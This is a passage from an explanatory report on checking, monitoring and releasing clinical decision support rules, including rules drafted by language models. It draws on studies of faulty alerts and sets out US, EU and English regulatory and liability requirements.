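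They classified 62 rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement, together 27% of all the rules that had fired. One rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients already taking one called carvedilol, because the drug list filed carvedilol under "alpha/beta blockers", a class the rule didn't include. Doctors' comments ranged from "He is on beta blocker!" to "you are stupid".

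Another rule warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. It also fired when the laboratory had entered text instead of a number. After staff corrected the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

A rule counted as broken if even one alert contradicted its stated logic, so some of the 62 may have worked properly most of the time. But the researchers didn't investigate rules with few comments, so the true number could be higher. Partners was introducing its silent runs and monitoring during the same period, so those checks hadn't removed every fault.

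Aaron and colleagues also looked for a quick way to decide which rules to investigate first. Because 75 of the 120 rules had a problem, a random selection of 20 would contain about 12 faulty ones. The top 20 contained eight faulty rules when ranked by how often clinicians commented, 16 when ranked by the share of comments that contained angry words or punctuation, and 17 when ranked by a trained text classifier. Partners chose a simpler solution, a daily email to its staff that contains every comment from the previous 24 hours and highlights the angry ones.

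Monitoring alerts through clinicians' comments depends on clinicians writing something useful. At two Saudi hospitals described in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians typed a reason for less than 0.5% of the alerts they dismissed, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings of letters. Comments also can't reveal cases where an alert should have fired but didn't.

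Hospitals rely heavily on staff to notice faults. For *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 people at three Sydney hospitals, who said that front-line clinicians detected most errors caused by the record system. But the paper cites an earlier study of two hospitals in which staff had noticed only 13% of 493 such errors before the study began.

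### Eight faults in a blood pressure alert

A trial in Boston shows how these sources of information work together. It used an alert for primary care patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. If a patient was taking 5 mg of lisinopril, for example, the alert recommended 10 mg and preselected the order for that dose. A fault in such a rule is riskier than one in a simple reminder, because a hurried doctor could accept the wrong order with one click.

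According to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the team ran the selection criteria on existing records before the trial to estimate how often the alert would fire and to check that the necessary data were available. Even so, *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions during the alert's development and use. The team reviewed reports of when the alert fired, but it traced the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and by reading patients' charts. Firing reports can show that something has changed, and a chart can then help explain why, for example by showing that a patient was already on the recommended drug.

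### Releasing and withdrawing a rule

These findings support releasing a rule in stages, although none of the studies tested a particular schedule. Below is one possible set of stages for the CT rule. The numbers are only examples, and a hospital would set its own before starting.

| Stage | Who sees the suggestion | Move to the next stage when | Pause when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent run | Nobody | Reviewers have judged fired and silent cases and the team has corrected the faults | Reviewers find advice that could injure a patient |
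| Pilot | GPs at three practices | Four weeks pass without a serious fault, and GPs find the suggestion practical | More than one in five sampled alerts is false |
| Full release | All GPs | | The weekly count doubles or halves without an explanation |

Each rule also needs a named owner who reads the reports and has the authority to switch the rule off. After reviewing about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues concluded that an alert needs both technical staff and a continuing owner among the people who use it. The owner needs a deputy too. In Oregon, the flu vaccine reminder stayed off for two seasons because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave both times.

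The share of alerts that clinicians dismiss is a poor threshold on its own. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, points out that a dismissal may reflect a duplicate message, bad timing or a sound clinical decision. At the Mayo Clinic, clinicians dismissed about 75% of alerts even after the researchers set aside the 11 most troublesome ones. A sudden rise in the share is more informative than a high share, and the owner should respond by reading charts.

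Switching a rule off stops its false alerts but doesn't recover the ones it missed. If the CT rule stopped firing, its owner would need to tell GPs, because some might have come to rely on it, and then search for the patients it had missed. For other faults, narrowing a rule may be better than withdrawing it. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert about isolation precautions only to infection control staff, without interrupting the bedside nurses, who considered that work outside their role.

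Some changes should prompt a new review even if the charts look normal:

- **Codes.** When a drug, diagnosis or laboratory code changes, an analyst checks every value set that uses it and adds a test patient with the new code.
- **Guidelines.** When NICE revises a recommendation, a clinician compares the two editions phrase by phrase and updates the expected answers before anyone edits the rule.
- **Local practice.** When a clinic opens or closes, or staff start to record something differently, the owner checks the trigger and looks at a new sample of charts.

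A finished rule doesn't need another review just because a new version of the language model that drafted it is released, since the rule itself stays the same. But the new model could make different kinds of mistakes, so reviewers' past success with the old model's drafts may not carry over. The hospital should record which model and instructions produced each rule. If one draft treats "new-onset" diabetes as diabetes from any year, staff can then search for the same mistake in every rule from that source. A system that uses a model to read patients' notes during care does need a new silent run whenever the model changes.

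### Fewer faulty alerts and fewer injuries

None of these studies shows that silent runs or monitoring reduce injuries to patients. Partners counted faults in alerts, Kassakian and colleagues counted anomalies, and Al Wahsh and colleagues say their method's effect on patients still needs research. There is reason to expect some benefit, since *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed decision support, notes that serious lapses linked to these systems have sometimes harmed patients. But a hospital could repair many faults that would never have injured anyone.

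The Boston blood pressure trial comes closest to measuring an effect on health. Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, randomised 174 clinicians or two-person teams caring for 2,026 patients. The alert appeared for half of the clinicians and teams and ran silently for the rest. After 180 days, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) had fallen by 14.6 mm Hg in patients whose clinicians saw the alert and by 11.7 mm Hg in the others, a statistically significant difference. The share of patients with controlled blood pressure didn't differ significantly (50.4% and 47.1%).

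The trial suggests that an alert can help patients even if it sometimes malfunctions. The trial can't show how much the monitoring contributed, because it compared the alert with no alert. To measure that, researchers would have to compare monitored rules with similar rules that had only the usual checks, and count outcomes such as late diagnoses and harmful drug doses. Such harms are rare, so the study would need many hospitals.

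A silent run can at least put an upper limit on the benefit. Clinicians can't see the alert during the run, so they decide as they would without it. If GPs already arrange a scan for 70 of every 100 patients who qualify, a working CT rule could change the decision for at most 30, and only some of those 30 would have cancer that an earlier scan could find.

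## What law and safety standards require of the review

The law requires few of the checks described so far. It mostly determines who is responsible for a rule and what records they must keep. It also covers two kinds of review that are easy to confuse. Before release, a reviewer decides whether the rule should run at all. After release, the clinician treating a patient decides whether to follow a particular recommendation.

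The treating clinician can't see an alert that a rule fails to raise, so a law that relies on bedside judgement leaves it to whoever approved the rule to catch these failures. The table shows what the main laws and standards required before release, as of early December 2026.

| Where the rule runs | Who must check it before release | Main record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, exempt from device law | Device law names nobody | None under device law |
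| United States, regulated as a medical device | The maker's design reviewers | What they reviewed, who took part and when |
| European Union, regulated as a medical device | A compliance specialist at the maker and, for most decision support, an outside body | Technical documentation, kept for at least ten years |
| England, in NHS care | A clinical safety officer, who must be a clinician | Hazard log and safety case report |

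### The American exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them:

1. The software doesn't process medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
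2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The criteria are law, but the guidance isn't binding, and a software maker can meet them in other ways.

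In an American clinic, the CT rule would probably meet the first two criteria, because it reads only ages and coded diagnoses. It is less certain to meet the third. The FDA accepts a list of options but not a "specific" output or directive, and it might count a CT scan with an ultrasound fallback as a single option. The clinic could then rely on a new policy, under which the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA could withdraw this policy, but only Congress can change the exemption.

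For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends describing the software's purpose, its inputs, and how its makers developed and validated it, all in plain language. This would be a natural place to disclose that a language model drafted the rule. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected. An alert from the CT rule might read:

> Consider an urgent direct access CT scan, or an urgent ultrasound if CT is not available.
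> Source: NICE recommendation 1.2.5, April 2026.
> Found in the record: age 67; weight loss, coded 3 November; nausea, coded today.
> Not checked: typed notes; scans at other hospitals.

A doctor who knows that the patient has been dieting could reject this suggestion. The display would also expose some faulty rules. Without the brackets, the alert for a 25-year-old would list only back pain, and the doctor could see that the recommendation doesn't apply.

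Doctors need time to make that judgement, so the FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in a presentation on the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that automation bias increases when a situation is urgent. The guidance doesn't set a limit in hours or days, but the FDA's examples give some idea of which decisions count as time-sensitive.

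| Outside the FDA's focus if the other criteria are met | Regulated as a device |
| --- | --- |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Reminds a clinician about preventive care | Raises an alarm for possible sepsis |

In the CT rule, "urgent" means within two weeks, so the rule is probably not time-critical in this sense.

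The exemption is a limited safeguard. It depends on whether the software is meant to make independent review possible, so a rule keeps it even if busy doctors accept alerts without reading them. The review also covers only recommendations that the software presents. A clear explanation inside an alert can't prevent the errors of omission that Faruq and Deoras mention, in which a clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them.

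If a rule counts as a medical device, its maker must follow the FDA's quality system regulation, which has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. The standard requires design reviews at planned stages, attended by representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists. The record of each review must identify the design, the participants and the date. The standard doesn't require a clinician to compare the rule with its guideline line by line.

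### Federal transparency rules that end this month

A different American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the criteria for certifying health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments.

A 2024 rule required certified software to let users see where its decision support came from. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the required details included a citation, the developer, the source of funding, and the release and revision dates. The software also had to disclose whether the decision support used certain demographic, social or health data.

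These requirements end on 28 December 2026 under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC removed them partly because developers said most clinical users didn't engage with the information. Certified software must still let users give feedback on decision support based on published evidence, which would include the CT rule.

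Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) describes objections from hospitals and clinicians that the change makes them responsible for vetting AI. Low use by ordinary clinicians is also a weak reason to withhold these details from reviewers. A doctor may never open the citation during an appointment, but someone approving a rule needs it to tell whether the rule follows an outdated guideline. Hospitals can still use contracts to require their suppliers to provide it.

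### European device law

Software can be a medical device in the European Union if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Snitem* (2017) that medical devices include software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The CT rule also applies medical logic to an individual's data, so it would very probably count as a medical device too.

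The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sorts devices into classes by risk. Its Rule 11 covers software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment:

| What the decision could cause | Class |
| --- | --- |
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less serious | IIa |

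The CT rule would be at least class IIa, and a strict reading could make it class III because a delayed diagnosis of pancreatic cancer can be fatal. Devices in class IIa or above need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that the authorities have approved for this work. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation. A Commission official quoted by RAPS (2026), a society for regulatory specialists, said one aim was to avoid putting software in a higher class when it has little effect on patients. The existing Rule 11 applies until the EU adopts a change.

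The maker must also have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance", who ensures that someone has properly checked each device before release. The compliance person can qualify with a degree in law or engineering, so the post doesn't guarantee that a clinician has read the rule. The maker must produce a clinical evaluation, which assesses the evidence that the device is safe and works as intended.

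A hospital that writes a rule for its own patients may be able to use an exemption for in-house devices. To qualify, it must have a quality management system, justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, document the design, and review experience from clinical use. The exemption doesn't allow the hospital to transfer the rule to another legal entity, so the rule might need a full assessment before a neighbouring hospital could use it.

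### Is a fixed rule an AI system?

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The language model that drafts a rule clearly meets this definition, and so does a system like CPGPrompt, in which a model interprets patients' notes. It is less clear whether the finished CT rule meets it.

The Act's introductory text excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". If a model drafted the CT rule, people didn't define it alone, so the exclusion may not apply even if a clinician approved every word. But the Act would still cover the rule only if it met the Act's definition of an AI system. The CT rule compares an age with a number and looks for codes, and it works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

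The counterargument is that the Act can cover systems that reason from encoded knowledge. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give older expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. Hundreds of linked rules that work from symptoms to a diagnosis would resemble such a system much more than the CT rule does. One fixed if-then rule probably isn't an AI system under the Act, but a maker can't treat the question as settled.

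If a rule does count, it is "high-risk" when it is itself a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. Article 14 of the Act then requires the maker to design it so that the people overseeing it during use can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

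These duties apply during use, so a reviewer's signature before release can't satisfy them. The Act's separate requirements for risk management, testing and technical documentation cover the stage before release.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices in 2026, and they now start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Systems already in use by then generally come under these duties only after a significant design change. Existing systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the consolidated text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

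Hospitals that use a model to draft rules must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with the model, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The original AI Act had required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Reviewers could use this training to practise on drafts with deliberately planted errors, though the law doesn't require that.

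### England's clinical safety standards

England has two safety standards for health software, and they can apply even when the software isn't a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy and use the software. A hospital that writes its own rule is both manufacturer and user, so it should expect to meet both standards. The standards apply in the same way whether a person or a model drafted the rule.

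Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, an experienced clinician with a current professional registration and knowledge of clinical risk management. The officer oversees the safety work and approves its main documents. They don't have to program or read every rule, so they may rely on a pharmacist's review of the drug lists or an analyst's search of local records.

The central working document is the hazard log. A hazard is something that could harm a patient, which is different from a software fault. A missing code in a value set is a fault, and the hazard is that a patient who may have cancer gets no suggestion. An entry for the CT rule might look like this:

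| Part of the entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | A patient who meets NICE's criteria gets no suggestion |
| Possible causes | The GP typed the weight loss as free text; the value set lacks a code |
| Possible harm | Later diagnosis of pancreatic cancer |
| Initial risk | The team's ratings of severity and likelihood |
| Controls | Test patients for each code; a search of typed notes during the silent run; a notice to GPs that the rule reads only codes |
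| Evidence | Test results and the report on the silent run |
| Remaining risk | New ratings, with the reason for accepting them |

The team then writes a clinical safety case report, using this evidence to argue that the software is safe enough for its intended use. Later modifications need a new safety assessment. So if an analyst adds a code to the "Weight Loss" list, the hospital should check whether the log and the report are still valid.

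The log is useful only if someone thinks of the right hazards. A team that never considered free-text notes could fill in the log completely for its other hazards and still approve a rule that misses patients. The standards also don't set a minimum number of test patients or require two independent reviewers, so a hospital has to decide how much evidence is enough. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a safety officer should check for a new version before starting.

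Device law applies separately in Great Britain, so meeting the standards doesn't replace complying with it. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes draft regulations that would bring British device law closer to the EU's, with adoption proposed for December 2026.

### Who pays when a flawed rule harms a patient

*Where Does Responsibility Lie?* analyses a hypothetical case under Australian law. A rule recommends a beta blocker for a heart patient who already takes one, the clinician prescribes it, and the patient dies three days later. The rule's error is nearly the same as the one Partners found with carvedilol.

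According to the analysis, a court would probably find that the clinician breached their duty to the patient. The clinician could have checked the medication record, and respected colleagues would be unlikely to testify that relying entirely on the software was competent practice. Evidence that decision support often malfunctions could count against the clinician, because it makes the harm easier to foresee.

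A claim against the software's developer is harder because the patient's family would first have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, whereas a doctor clearly owes one. In this example, the doctor therefore carries much of the legal risk, despite having the least opportunity to inspect the rule.

A doctor who should have recognised possible cancer can't excuse the mistake on the grounds that the software gave no alert. To win a claim against the developer, the patient would also have to show that a working alert would probably have changed the doctor's decision and the outcome. That may be difficult if doctors often dismiss similar alerts.

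The answer also depends on the country:

- **European Union.** A new product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts can presume some of these facts when technical complexity makes them excessively hard to prove. A hospital that substantially modifies a supplier's software could become liable as its manufacturer.
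- **England.** An NHS hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows claims over defective products without proof of negligence, but it is uncertain whether the Act covers software that a supplier delivers online.
- **United States.** The FDA exemption doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit. State law governs most claims, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

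A pharmacist who approves a rule may affect thousands of patients without meeting any of them, and it is unclear when the pharmacist would owe them a personal duty of care. If the hospital employs the pharmacist, a claim would more likely be against the hospital. The company that provides the language model is even further removed from patients, and its contract may make the hospital responsible for checking the output.

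In any of these cases, a signature beside "approved" wouldn't show a court what the reviewer had checked. A more useful record identifies the version of the rule, the edition of the guideline, the display the reviewer read, the expected answers and test results, and any questions that an analyst or specialist answered. It should also name the parts that the reviewer didn't check. A GP who compared the CT rule's logic with NICE's text but never saw the code lists should be able to sign for the logic without appearing to have approved the lists.
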